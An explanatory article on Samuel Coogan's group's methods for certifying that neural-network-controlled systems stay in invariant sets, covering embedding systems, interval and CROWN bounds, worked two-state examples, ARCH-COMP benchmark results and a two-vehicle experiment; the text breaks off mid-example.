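# Samuel Coogan's work on forward invariance and embedding systems for neural network controllers

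## Safety for a fixed time and safety for all time

Samuel Coogan is a control theorist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose stated focus is scalable tools for verifying and controlling robots and other machines, with an emphasis on transport. With Akash Harapanahalli, also of Georgia Tech, and Saber Jafarpour, of the University of Colorado Boulder, Coogan developed a way to prove that a physical system steered by a neural network will never leave a chosen set of states. Their proof uses an embedding system, a larger deterministic system that tracks a lower and an upper bound on each quantity of the original.

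Engineers like neural networks as controllers because a trained network takes little computation to run. A common alternative, model predictive control, solves an optimisation problem at every step, and a network trained to imitate its solutions replaces that work with a few matrix multiplications. However, a small change in a network's input can greatly change its output. In a control loop, the output changes the machine's state, which becomes the next input, so a small error can grow with each pass.

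### The setting

The system is modelled by a differential equation, x' = f(x, u, w), where x' is the rate at which the state x changes. The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. For one car following another, it can be six numbers, the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. The control input u is what the controller can command, such as the rear car's acceleration, and the disturbance w is what the designer cannot predict, such as wind or a modelling error. The designer needs to know only a bounded set W that contains w at all times, not w itself or its probabilities. The function f is the engineer's model of the physics. The controller is a neural network N that takes the state and returns the input, u = N(x). Substituting this into the equation gives the closed-loop system x' = f(x, N(x), w).

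After training, N no longer changes, so the only unknowns left are the starting state and the disturbance. Each choice of those two produces one trajectory. There are infinitely many choices, and a simulation follows one at a time, so no number of clean simulations amounts to a proof. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, work instead with definitions that take in all trajectories at once:

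- The reachable set R(t, X₀) contains every state the system can be in at time t, over every start in the set X₀ and every disturbance that stays in W.
- A set S is robustly forward invariant if R(t, S) lies inside S for every t ≥ 0. A system that starts in S stays in S, whatever the disturbance does within its bounds.
- An invariant set is also attracting if all trajectories from some stated larger region approach it. However thin a margin one draws around the set, each of those trajectories eventually comes within the margin for good.

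The same paper explains why the group wants guarantees without an end time. Because networks are sensitive to perturbations and the system is uncertain, Harapanahalli and colleagues call it "paramount to verify safe system behavior for an infinite time horizon" in safety-critical uses. For example, a driver may leave cruise control on for four hours, and a proof about the first five seconds covers almost none of that time. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, define safety as staying in safe states at all future times.

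Coogan's group worked on finite-time analysis before turning to forward invariance, and continued with it afterward. In his talk *Contraction-guided safety and reachability analysis of neural network controlled systems*, given at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* in 2023, Coogan approached safety through reachable sets. The aim of that approach is to bound the system's possible states quickly enough to do so while it runs, whereas the search for invariant sets happens offline.

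### Finite-horizon reachability and the wrapping effect

Finite-horizon reachability analysis checks whether a system that starts in a set X₀ can reach an unsafe state by an end time T. Computing the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable, so tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state between time 0 and time T, every trajectory from X₀ is safe over that period. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may not actually be able to reach that state.

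A fixed-time safety guarantee holds only up to its stated end time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a verifier for systems that move in discrete steps, includes the number of steps T in the system's definition, along with the physics and the controller, and specifies unsafe states only for steps 0 to T. A certificate of this kind does not rule out a crash at step T + 1.

Choosing a larger T works up to a point, but the computed bound can become much too wide over time. For example, the system x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ only rotates its states. If it starts from a square of states centred on the origin, the true reachable set is always that square, rotated, with its size unchanged. But a method that stores sets as boxes with sides along the axes has to draw a new upright box around the tilted square, and after an eighth of a turn that box is √2 times as wide as the square. The method then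 carries the whole box forward, including its empty corners, and boxes it again. Repeating this every eighth of a turn makes the bound 16 times too wide after one full turn. Re-boxing at every instant makes it e^(2π), or about 535, times too wide. Control theorists call this the wrapping effect.

A neural network controller adds uncertainty about the state because the tool can only bound the network's output, and that bound is loose. In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) derived an upper limit on the width of their boxes and found that it grows exponentially with time. The growth depends on how fast the closed loop drives nearby states apart, how wide the starting box is, and how loosely the verifier bounds the network. The usual remedy is to cut the starting box into pieces,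 analyse each piece and take the union of the results. This helps a good deal but requires many more computations.

Researchers outside Coogan's group make much the same assessment. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, describes closed-loop reachability tools as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because approximation errors compound. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) states that automated tools' performance degrades rapidly as systems get larger or horizons get longer.

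### Invariance, and how it extends a finite proof

An invariance certificate holds for all time. A continuous trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so if the motion at every boundary point is inward or along the boundary under every allowed disturbance, a trajectory that starts inside never leaves. Checking this condition doesn't require following the system forward through time, so errors don't accumulate.

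However, the certificate covers only trajectories that start inside S, so it doesn't establish whether a car that starts just outside will enter S or crash. Finding a useful S is also hard. The set of all possible states is invariant, but it is useless because it includes the unsafe states. A useful S must be small enough to exclude them and have no outward motion anywhere on its edge. Techniques for finding such sets go back decades. One is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory. Harapanahalli and colleagues report that applying these techniques naively generally fails when the loop contains a large, highly nonlinear network.

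In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik judged that invariance had proved extremely challenging to achieve beyond the simplest dynamics, so they trained controllers to be provably safe for a fixed number of steps instead. Their motivating example is a drone that needs 50 steps to get past a series of obstacles. A finite proof is enough for a task that ends, but their view of invariance seems too pessimistic. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024), Harapanahalli and Coogan trained controllers together with certified invariant sets and scaled to systems with more than 50 states, though with only two examples.

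Nor does anyone have to choose. Write U for the unsafe states and R̄(t, X₀) for the computed set that contains the true reachable set. Suppose that

- R̄(t, X₀) contains no state of U for any t from 0 to T,
- R̄(T, X₀) lies entirely inside an invariant set S, and
- S contains no state of U.

Then every trajectory from X₀ is safe up to time T, is in S at time T, and never leaves S afterwards, so a finite computation guarantees safety for all time. For example, a quadrotor might have five seconds to climb from the ground into a narrow band of altitudes. A reachability proof can cover the climb, but an invariant set inside the band can't, because the climb starts outside the band. If the computed set ends inside an invariant set around the hovering state, the hover needs no further computation. Harapanahalli and colleagues propose using this for monitoring, where a system's safety specification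 extends to infinite time once the system is certain to enter an invariant set.

### What the certificate takes for granted

The group's invariance certificates are theorems about the equation x' = f(x, N(x), w), so they hold for a real machine only as far as the equation does. The model f has to be right, or its error has to be covered by the disturbance w. The disturbance has to stay in W, because one gust beyond those bounds can push the state out of S, where the theorem no longer applies. Someone also has to check separately that S contains no unsafe state, since an invariant set can be unsafe. For example, the states in which a car has already crashed may well form an invariant set. Finally, the network has to receive the true state, though Harapanahalli and colleagues show how to relax this condition when the measurement error has known bounds, by bounding the network's output over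 a correspondingly wider box.

It is easier to overlook the assumption about timing. The 2023 invariance paper takes the controller to be "continuously applied", so that the command changes at every instant along with the state. Digital controllers do not work like that. As Harapanahalli and colleagues themselves observe in their partitioning paper, nobody can evaluate N at each instant in practice. A real controller reads the state at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and holds its output in between, which engineers call sample-and-hold or zero-order hold. Between the readings at tⱼ and tⱼ₊₁ the system then obeys

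x'(t) = f(x(t), N(x(tⱼ)), w(t)).

The command is computed from an earlier state, x(tⱼ), so at the edge of S it may not move the system inward, even if N(x(t)) would. Fast sampling keeps the difference between the two commands small, but a proof has to include a margin for it.

Finite-horizon tools can account for sample-and-hold control, in which the command stays constant between readings. At each reading, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the network's output with CROWN, an algorithm that encloses the output between linear functions of the input. The method then holds the command constant while it propagates the physics to the next reading. A reachable set can be combined with an invariant set only if both proofs concern the same closed loop, so a reachable set computed under sample-and-hold cannot simply be joined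 to an invariant set certified under continuous feedback.

### The finite-horizon tools in 2026

The timing assumption visibly affects ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" among verification tools whose organisers decline to rank the entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural network controllers, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. Harapanahalli and Coogan, two of the report's co-authors, entered their tool immrax. The other tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach.

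The problems are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers per network and time horizons of 0.4 to 40 seconds, but the set of solved cases has barely changed since 2025. No tool has fully verified the benchmark in which a spacecraft must keep to a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another. CORA's simulated runs look stable while its computed reachable set "explodes over time". Wrapping typically appears this way, although Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of the speed limit. On the five-second quadrotor climb, CROWN-Reach succeeded by splitting the starting box into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

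Outside the competition, *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026) reports an order-of-magnitude improvement over the previous state of the art, again for reachable sets computed forward in time.

The cruise-control benchmark resembles the example of two cars above. The lead car suddenly brakes, and the tool has to show that for the next five seconds the gap stays above a safe distance, set at 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. Each initial position and speed can take any value within a given range, and the controller updates every 0.1 seconds. All four tools verified the benchmark, and immrax took 0.12 seconds. The table lists this case with others that all four tools attempted. In TORA, a rotating weight balances a cart on a spring, and the navigation task sends a simple robot around an obstacle.

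| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | verified, 3.18 s | verified, 2.92 s | verified, 0.49 s | verified, 0.12 s |
| TORA, tanh controller, 5 s | verified, 2.36 s | verified, 5.85 s | verified, 0.12 s | verified, 0.04 s |
| TORA, sigmoid controller, 5 s | verified, 4.73 s | verified, 7.05 s | verified, 0.15 s | verified, 0.04 s |
| Navigation, robust controller, 6 s | verified, 2.27 s | verified, 22.46 s | verified, 7.58 s | verified, 32.64 s |
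| Single pendulum, 1 s | verified, 4.08 s | verified, 0.65 s | verified, 4.14 s | violation, 0.03 s |

The speed results for immrax warrant some caution, mainly because it supports only continuous feedback, while the benchmarks specify sample-and-hold, so its times are for a somewhat different problem. Its developers also reported results on only five of the 12 benchmarks. On the navigation task, they had to split the initial set into 225 pieces, and immrax was the slowest of the four tools. They used the group's interval method for cruise control and, for the other cases in the table, a newer method that tracks sets with tilted faces, from *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025).

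On the single pendulum, this difference reversed the result. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity of at most 0.2. The controller has to bring the angle to 1 radian or less within half a second and keep it between 0 and 1 until the end of the first second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does so when the command updates every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, the property is false, because a simulation from the upper corner of the starting box misses the deadline. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed-loop systems, although the physics and the network are the same. Attitude control may be a second case, but its entry for immrax is unusable because Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in their table and describe the benchmark as verified in their text. One pendulum can't show how often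 the timing matters, but it does show that a proof under continuous feedback does not carry over to a digital controller without a further argument about what happens between updates.

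## How an embedding system certifies a box

Certifying a box in n dimensions requires ruling out outward motion on all 2n of its faces. Each face contains infinitely many states, so checking them one by one is impossible. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the motion over each whole face, which reduces the check to the signs of 2n numbers.

A constructed example with two states is small enough to work by hand:

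x₁' = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u + w
x₂' = 0.5x₁ − x₂

The disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Without control the system is unstable. The controller is a network with two neurons, u = −2ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(−x₁), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This simplifies to u = −2x₁, but a verification tool works from the weights and has to derive this. The box to certify is [−1, 1]², the states with both coordinates between −1 and 1.

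### Bounds over a box

An inclusion function takes a box of inputs and returns lower and upper bounds on a function's output that hold for every input in the box. The simplest kind replaces each elementary operation in a formula with its interval version. It is fast, but the bounds depend on how the formula is written. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023), which presents the group's software for these calculations, illustrates this with (x₁ + x₂)² over [−1, 1]². This form gives the interval [0, 4], but the equivalent expansion x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives [−2, 4] because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate unknown.

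Another kind uses an interval matrix J that contains every value of the function's partial derivatives over the box. By the mean value theorem, if c is a fixed point in the box, f(x) lies in f(c) + J(x − c) for every x in the box. As the box shrinks, the excess width of this bound falls with the square of the box's width, while the excess width of the operation-by-operation bound generally falls only in proportion to the box's width.

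Neither the operation-by-operation method nor the derivative method always gives the tighter bound. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares them on a box of half-width 0.1. For (x₁ + x₂)², the operation-by-operation method gave the exact range, [0, 0.04], while a derivative bound taken from the box's centre gave [−0.08, 0.08]. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, a derivative bound taken from a corner was exact and the operation-by-operation bound was too wide. A user can compute both and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds.

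### Linear bounds on the network

Bounds computed one operation at a time quickly become loose for a neural network, because they drop the connection between the network's output and its input. CROWN keeps part of that connection. Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) to certify that small changes in the input can't change a classifier's answer.

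The algorithm needs a range for the input of each neuron over the region in question. Within that range, it encloses the neuron's activation function between two straight lines. Then it works backward from the output, replacing neurons with lines one layer at a time. For an upper bound on the output, a neuron with a positive weight gets its upper line and a neuron with a negative weight gets its lower line. What remains is a linear function of the network's input. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the variant in which both lines have the same slope, so that a single matrix C appears on both sides:

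Cx + d₋ ≤ N(x) ≤ Cx + d₊ for every x in the region.

For a ReLU neuron whose input has the same sign throughout the region, the two lines coincide and the bound is exact. All the error comes from neurons whose input can have either sign. In the example, x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 over the whole box, so both neurons are of this kind. ReLU(x₁) lies between x₁/2 and x₁/2 + 1/2, ReLU(−x₁) lies between −x₁/2 and −x₁/2 + 1/2, and CROWN arrives at

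−2x₁ − 1 ≤ u ≤ −2x₁ + 1.

The slope is right, but the offset can be wrong by up to 1. On the face x₁ = −1 alone, both signs are fixed, and CROWN returns u = −2x₁ exactly.

Computing the bounds takes a moderate amount of computation, which grows as k²M³ for a network with k layers of M neurons. Zhang and colleagues computed bounds for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The invariance method also works with any other algorithm that produces bounds of this form.

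### Keeping the controller's stabilising effect

The next step combines the bounds on the network with bounds on the physics. Let Jₓ and Jᵤ be interval matrices that contain the derivatives of f with respect to the state and the control input. Write X for the box of states and D for the interval from d₋ to d₊. The closed-loop inclusion function of Harapanahalli and colleagues is

F(X) = (Jₓ + JᵤC)X + JᵤD + R,

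where R collects the effect of the disturbance and the value of f at the reference point.

The important term is Jₓ + JᵤC, where Jₓ describes how a change in the state affects the motion directly and JᵤC describes how it affects the motion through the controller. Adding the two before multiplying by the box lets opposing effects cancel. In the example, x₁ affects its own rate of change with a coefficient of +1 directly and −2 through the controller. The coefficients sum to −1, so the two effects together contribute between −1 and 1 over the whole box. Bounding them separately gives [−1, 1] for the direct effect and [−2, 2] for the controller, or [−3, 3] in total. With the x₂ term and the disturbance, the separate lower bound on x₁' is −1 − 0.5 − 2 − 0.1 = −3.6. This bound is too loose to certify the box because it includes an impossible case, in which a state at x₁ = −1 receives the command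 meant for x₁ = 1.

The interaction-aware paper compares three increasingly careful analyses of another two-state system, x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂ and x₂' = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with the linear controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The aim is to certify boxes around the origin with half-widths h₁ and h₂.

- The crudest method allows any command that the controller gives anywhere in the box. It can't certify a single box, although the system is stable even without the controller. At the state (0, h₂), for example, it has to allow the command 3h₂, which belongs to the opposite state and pushes x₂ outward.
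- Bounding the command separately on each face certifies every box with h₁/h₂ between 0.5 and 1.25.
- Adding the coefficients first certifies every box with h₁/h₂ between 0.5 and 2.5, which are all the invariant boxes there are.

The last two differ because of how x₁ affects x₂'. The physics contributes +1 and the controller −3, so the true coefficient is −2. Separate bounds on the two effects have to allow for a combined strength of 4.

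Jafarpour and colleagues proved that, for systems with linear physics, adding first never gives a looser reachable set. They have no such theorem for nonlinear physics, where the derivative bounds have errors of their own. On a simulated vehicle with nonlinear steering, adding first was more accurate over short periods but lost its advantage as the computed boxes grew. A refinement called the mixed Jacobian improved the results with little extra computation. It moves from the reference point to x one coordinate at a time, so most derivatives need a bound over only part of the box. Harapanahalli and Coogan used it in their later work on training, where the toolbox immrax constructs the bounds automatically.

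### The embedding system

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the lower and upper edges of the box in coordinate i. The embedding system treats these 2n edges as its states and moves them according to two rules:

aᵢ' = the lower bound of F on xᵢ' over the face xᵢ = aᵢ
bᵢ' = the upper bound of F on xᵢ' over the face xᵢ = bᵢ

The embedding system depends on the disturbance only through its known bounds, so it is deterministic. It has 2n states, where the original uncertain system has n.

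Because each rule concerns a single face, CROWN runs on one face at a time. In the example, on the face x₁ = −1, the controller contributes exactly 2, and the worst case for the other terms is x₂ = −1 and w = −0.1. This gives a₁' = −1 − 0.5 + 2 − 0.1 = 0.4. On the face x₂ = −1, the worst case is x₁ = −1, which gives a₂' = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. By symmetry, the upper edges move at −0.4 and −0.5, so all four edges move inward.

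With the looser CROWN bounds for the whole box, the first of these numbers would have been 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the test would have failed. The tighter bounds require a separate CROWN run for each face, which is practical in an offline search.

### Why one evaluation is enough

The box is robustly forward invariant if it meets the sign condition, which is that aᵢ' ≥ 0 and bᵢ' ≤ 0 for every i (Proposition 1 of the invariance paper).

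The boundary test described earlier rests on a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. For a system whose trajectories are unique, passing the test is both necessary and sufficient for invariance. For a box, the test requires xᵢ' to be at least 0 everywhere on the face xᵢ = aᵢ and at most 0 everywhere on the face xᵢ = bᵢ. At a corner, several of these requirements apply together. If the sign condition holds, aᵢ' is at least 0. Since aᵢ' is a lower bound on xᵢ' over the lower face, xᵢ' is also at least 0 at every state on that face, whatever the disturbance. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the upper faces, so the box is invariant by Nagumo's theorem.

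A failed test is usually inconclusive, because the bound may be loose. It is conclusive only with the minimal inclusion function, which returns the tightest possible interval. With that function, a negative aᵢ' means that some state on the face moves outward under some allowed disturbance, so the sign condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Computing the minimal function is generally intractable. For linear physics and a ReLU network, Harapanahalli and colleagues formulate the calculation as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This approach can handle small networks.

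In the two-state example, the bounds happen to be exact on every face that matters, so a box that fails the test is not invariant. For the taller box with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−3, 3], the lower edge in x₁ moves outward at −1 − 1.5 + 2 − 0.1 = −0.6. A trajectory that starts at the corner (−1, −3) with w = −0.1 leaves the box before coming back toward the origin. A stable system can have many boxes that aren't invariant, so someone still has to choose a suitable box or a set of another shape.

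### Nested boxes and an attracting set

Theorem 1 gives further results about a box that passes the test, provided the inclusion function is monotone, meaning that a smaller box never gets looser bounds. If one box contains another at the start, the embedding system then keeps them nested in the same order as they evolve.

Let B(t) be the box that the embedding system reaches at time t from a certified box B(0). The sign condition ensures that B(h) lies inside B(0) for a short time h. If the embedding system runs from both boxes for a further time t, B(t + h) lies inside B(t), because the system preserves nesting. The boxes therefore shrink or stay the same, and each one satisfies the sign condition and is invariant. The lower edges can only rise and the upper edges can only fall, but they can't cross, so they converge to a limit box. Every trajectory that starts in B(0) is inside B(t) at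 time t, so the limit box is an attracting set for all of B(0).

The example is symmetric, so its half-widths r₁ and r₂ describe each box completely. They follow

r₁' = −r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.1
r₂' = 0.5r₁ − r₂

and starting from [−1, 1]² they shrink as follows.

| Time | Half-width in x₁ | Half-width in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 0.189 |
| Limit | 0.133 | 0.067 |

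This is a form of stability in which trajectories converge to a set, but not necessarily to a point. If w stays at 0.1, the state settles at (0.133, 0.067), a corner of the limit box. If w stays at −0.1, it settles at the opposite corner, and if w keeps changing, it may never settle. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest using an invariant set in place of the traditional equilibrium point when a system has disturbances.

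In the example, the size of the limit box comes entirely from the disturbance, and with w = 0 the boxes would shrink to the origin. In general, loose bounds can also widen the limit box. The two causes can't be separated using the theorem, so a wide limit box doesn't show that the real system's state varies that much.

One can also run the embedding system backward in time, which enlarges the box for as long as the sign condition holds. Starting from [−1, 1]², the half-widths grow to about 1.93 and 3.67 before the condition fails. That limit depends on the starting box, and a larger square such as [−10, 10]² passes the test directly.

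### The same trajectory without the sign condition

The group first used this kind of embedding system for finite-horizon reachability. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) proved that, for any starting box, the box B(t) contains the set reachable from it at time t. Their theorem has no sign condition, so B(t) may grow.

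The taller box from before isn't invariant, but its embedding trajectory still bounds the reachable set. The box first widens in x₁ and narrows in x₂. After about 0.49 time units, its half-widths are 1.125 and 2.05, and the sign condition holds from then on. The short reachability calculation has ended in an invariant box, so the two proofs combine as described earlier.

The paper offers one variant that runs CROWN separately for the faces of the box, and faster ones that run it once per time step for the whole box. For ReLU networks, Jafarpour and colleagues proved that the face-by-face variant always gives boxes at least as tight as the others. All the variants need only one simulation of 2n equations. Their successor in the interaction-aware paper handled a simulated vehicle platoon with up to 200 states. In that paper's five-step test with linear physics, the group's tool, which also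 split the starting box into pieces, took 1.8 seconds to compute a set of area 0.0099. The closest competitor took 3.1 seconds to compute a set of area 0.010.

Even perfect bounds on each face don't prevent the wrapping effect. The interaction-aware paper notes that the minimal inclusion function can give a reachable set whose error is proportional to the size of the starting box.

The method has since been applied to controllers that are not neural networks. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) studies safety filters, which solve an optimisation problem at each instant to keep a system inside a safe set. These filters already guarantee invariance, but they can leave the system stuck at an unwanted resting point. To predict this while the system runs, Ajeyemi and colleagues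 train a network to imitate the filter, then simulate the resulting embedding system. They enlarge each box by a margin that covers the difference between the system's trajectories under the network and under the filter.

### Origins in mixed monotone systems

The embedding idea predates its use with neural networks. In a monotone system, raising one state never slows the growth of another, so two trajectories from opposite corners of a box bound all others that start in the box. The closed loop in the two-state example is monotone, but most systems are not, because some of their interactions are competitive, meaning that an increase in one state pushes another down.

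Mixed monotone theory handles both kinds with a decomposition function, which takes two copies of the state. The function increases with the first copy, apart from each state variable's effect on itself, and decreases with the second. It equals f when the two copies are equal. For example, if x₂ pushes x₁ down, the upper edge of x₂ drives the lower edge of x₁. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) reports that every system of the general form it considers has a decomposition function. Finding a formula for a useful one is harder. The paper also mentions earlier applications to transport and biology.

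Matthew Abate, then also at Georgia Tech, and Coogan applied the idea to invariant sets in *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems* (2020). They cite work on mixed monotone systems going back to 1994, and a version of the embedding that keeps the disturbance as an unknown input. They instead fixed the disturbance at its worst-case limits, which made the embedding system deterministic, and thought the potential of this step was underappreciated. Their main theorem already contains the nested invariant boxes and the attracting limit. They also proved that, for a monotone system whose trajectories settle under each extreme disturbance, no smaller box inside the limit box is invariant. The limit box in the two-state example is therefore as small as possible.

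The 2023 invariance paper replaced decomposition functions with inclusion functions. A decomposition function must equal f when the box shrinks to a single point. Proposition 1 and Theorem 1 do not require this, so they also work with network verifiers whose bounds are not tight even at a single state.

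## Tilted sets, polytopes and the two-vehicle test

For many machines, no useful box is invariant, however good the controller. A motor applies a force, the force changes the velocity, and only the velocity changes the position. The simplest model of this is the double integrator, where x₁ is the position, x₂ is the velocity and u is the force on a unit mass:

x₁' = x₂
x₂' = u

Harapanahalli and Coogan use this system to show why boxes fail. At the corner (1, 1) of the box [−1, 1]², the position is at its upper limit and the velocity is 1, so the system leaves the box. The force doesn't appear in the equation for x₁, so no controller can prevent this. The same is true of any box around the origin that allows a positive velocity, because its right-hand face contains states that are moving right. Tighter bounds on the network wouldn't help, because no controller can make these boxes invariant.

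A suitable set has to allow less speed toward a limit as the position gets closer to it. Some of the set's sides must therefore be tilted, so that they constrain position and velocity together.

### A change of coordinates

The 2023 invariance paper still uses a box, but in new coordinates y = Tx, where T is an invertible n × n matrix. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the original states. A box in y is a parallelotope in x, or a parallelogram if there are two states.

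Suppose that the controller of the double integrator is u = −2x₁ − 3x₂. It is linear, which keeps the arithmetic short. The new coordinates

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂
y₂ = −x₁ − x₂

separate the closed loop into two independent equations, y₁' = −y₁ and y₂' = −2y₂. Both coordinates shrink toward zero, so every box in y that contains the origin is invariant. For example, the box with |y₁| and |y₂| at most 0.5 is a parallelogram in x with corners at (1, −1.5), (0, 0.5), (−1, 1.5) and (0, −0.5). At the rightmost corner the velocity is −1.5, so the system is already on its way back.

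By Theorem 2 of the paper, which covers the general case, if a box in y passes the sign condition for the transformed system, the corresponding parallelotope in x is robustly forward invariant. This follows because each trajectory in y corresponds to exactly one trajectory in x. Nested families carry over for the same reason.

The bounds need some care in the new coordinates. For the network, Harapanahalli and colleagues add T⁻¹ as an extra linear layer at the front. CROWN can then take y as its input and work on each tilted face directly, without first enclosing the face in a larger upright box. For the physics, the obvious approach is to rewrite f in terms of y and bound the new formulas. In practice these formulas are often so complicated that interval arithmetic gives very loose results. The group instead bounds the derivatives in the original coordinates, over an upright box that contains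 the parallelotope, and applies T afterward. The resulting inclusion function for a box Y is

G(Y) = T(Jₓ + JᵤC'T)T⁻¹Y + TJᵤD' + TR.

Here C' and D' are CROWN's slope and offsets with respect to y, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. As in the original coordinates, the direct effect of the state and its effect through the controller can cancel.

The group chooses T by linearising the closed loop around an equilibrium, which gives a matrix A, and taking T from the Jordan decomposition A = T⁻¹ΛT. If Λ is diagonal with negative entries, each coordinate of the linearised system decays independently, as in the example. The real system also has disturbances and nonlinear terms, so the box can be neither too small nor too large. In a coordinate that decays at rate λ under a disturbance of up to δ, the half-width must be at least δ/λ, or the disturbance can push the state out.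 If the box is too large, the linear approximation and the network bounds become too inaccurate to prove invariance.

### The leader and the follower

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles that move in a plane. Each vehicle has a position and a velocity in two directions, so the system has eight states. The acceleration in each direction is 20 tanh(u/20) plus a disturbance, so the command u can contribute at most 20. The disturbance is at most 0.005, or one four-thousandth of that limit.

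A neural network steers the leader. It takes the leader's position and velocity as its four inputs, has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each, and returns two acceleration commands. The group trained it to imitate a model predictive controller, using 5.7 million data points computed offline. That controller drove the leader to the origin while avoiding four circular obstacles of radius 2.25, centred at (±4, ±4). It treated the obstacles as 33% larger than they were, but included a slack variable, which lets an optimiser violate a constraint for a penalty.

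The follower has no network. Its command in each direction is 6 times its distance from the leader plus 7 times the difference in velocity.

The group first ran the system without disturbances until both vehicles came to rest at about (0.01, 0). The linearised system at that point has eigenvalues of −6, −6, −4.12, −4.26, −0.93, −0.95, −1 and −1. The values of −6 and −1 come from the follower's rule, since they solve s² + 7s + 6 = 0. The other four come from the leader under its network. All eight are real and negative, so the equilibrium is locally stable and the decomposition gives a usable T.

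For the first set, the group chose a box in y with half-widths of 0.05 in four coordinates, 0.08 in two and 0.11 in two. It passed the sign condition, and the check took 0.38 seconds. In the original coordinates, this set lies within the following distances of the equilibrium, in each direction:

| Quantity | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Velocity | 0.06 | 0.325 |

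The nearest obstacle edge is about 3.4 from the equilibrium, more than 50 times the leader's range. The certificate therefore proves that the leader stays near its goal once it is there, but not that it avoids the obstacles on the way. The obstacles enter the experiment only through the training data. Verifying the leader's path to the goal would require a separate reachability proof that ends inside the set.

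The model also ignores collisions between the vehicles. The follower's rule includes no gap, so the two centres of mass coincide at the equilibrium, and the certified set, taken literally, contains a crash. The experiment is a good test of the mathematics on an eight-state system with a moderately large network, but it doesn't establish that the controller is safe for driving.

### The family of 93 sets

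The group ran the embedding system forward from the first set until it had approximately converged, and backward to enlarge the set. This produced 93 nested parallelotopes in 40.28 seconds, or about 0.43 seconds each. The innermost approximates an attracting set for all the others.

The theorem about nested families applies to the exact trajectory of the embedding system, but a computer can only approximate that trajectory. Harapanahalli and colleagues used Euler's method, which holds the speed of every edge constant during each step. They took 90 steps of 0.1 forward in time, and steps of 0.05 backward until the sign condition failed. The total of 93 sets would fit one initial set, 90 forward and two backward. If so, the initial set was already close to the largest this procedure could reach.

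The backward run tested the sign condition as it went, because it had to stop if the condition failed. For the forward sets, the paper cites the two theorems and reports no separate tests. This leaves a small gap in the proof, because Euler's method only approximates the set in the theorem.

The gap is probably harmless. With monotone bounds, an Euler step preserves the sign condition if it is short enough that no edge overshoots. For a linear system with independent coordinates, the step multiplied by the fastest decay rate must be at most 1, and here the product is about 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The missing test would also add almost no computation, because each Euler step already computes the speeds of all the edges and the test only needs to check their signs. Coogan's laboratory, FACTSLAB, lists the code for the paper as a public repository, so others can add the check.

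### More faces than states

A parallelotope in n dimensions has only n pairs of opposite faces, which is sometimes too few. Suppose two coordinates spiral inward, decaying at rate a while rotating at b radians per unit time. In the coordinates where the rotation is circular, no box is invariant if b exceeds a, because the rotation carries the corners out faster than the decay pulls them in. A regular octagon is invariant for b up to about 2.4a.

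Extra faces also help when the designer has fixed limits to respect. Suppose that the position and velocity of the double integrator must both stay between −1 and 1. The largest parallelogram that fits, with sides in the directions used above, has an area of 0.5. Now take the hexagon

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.

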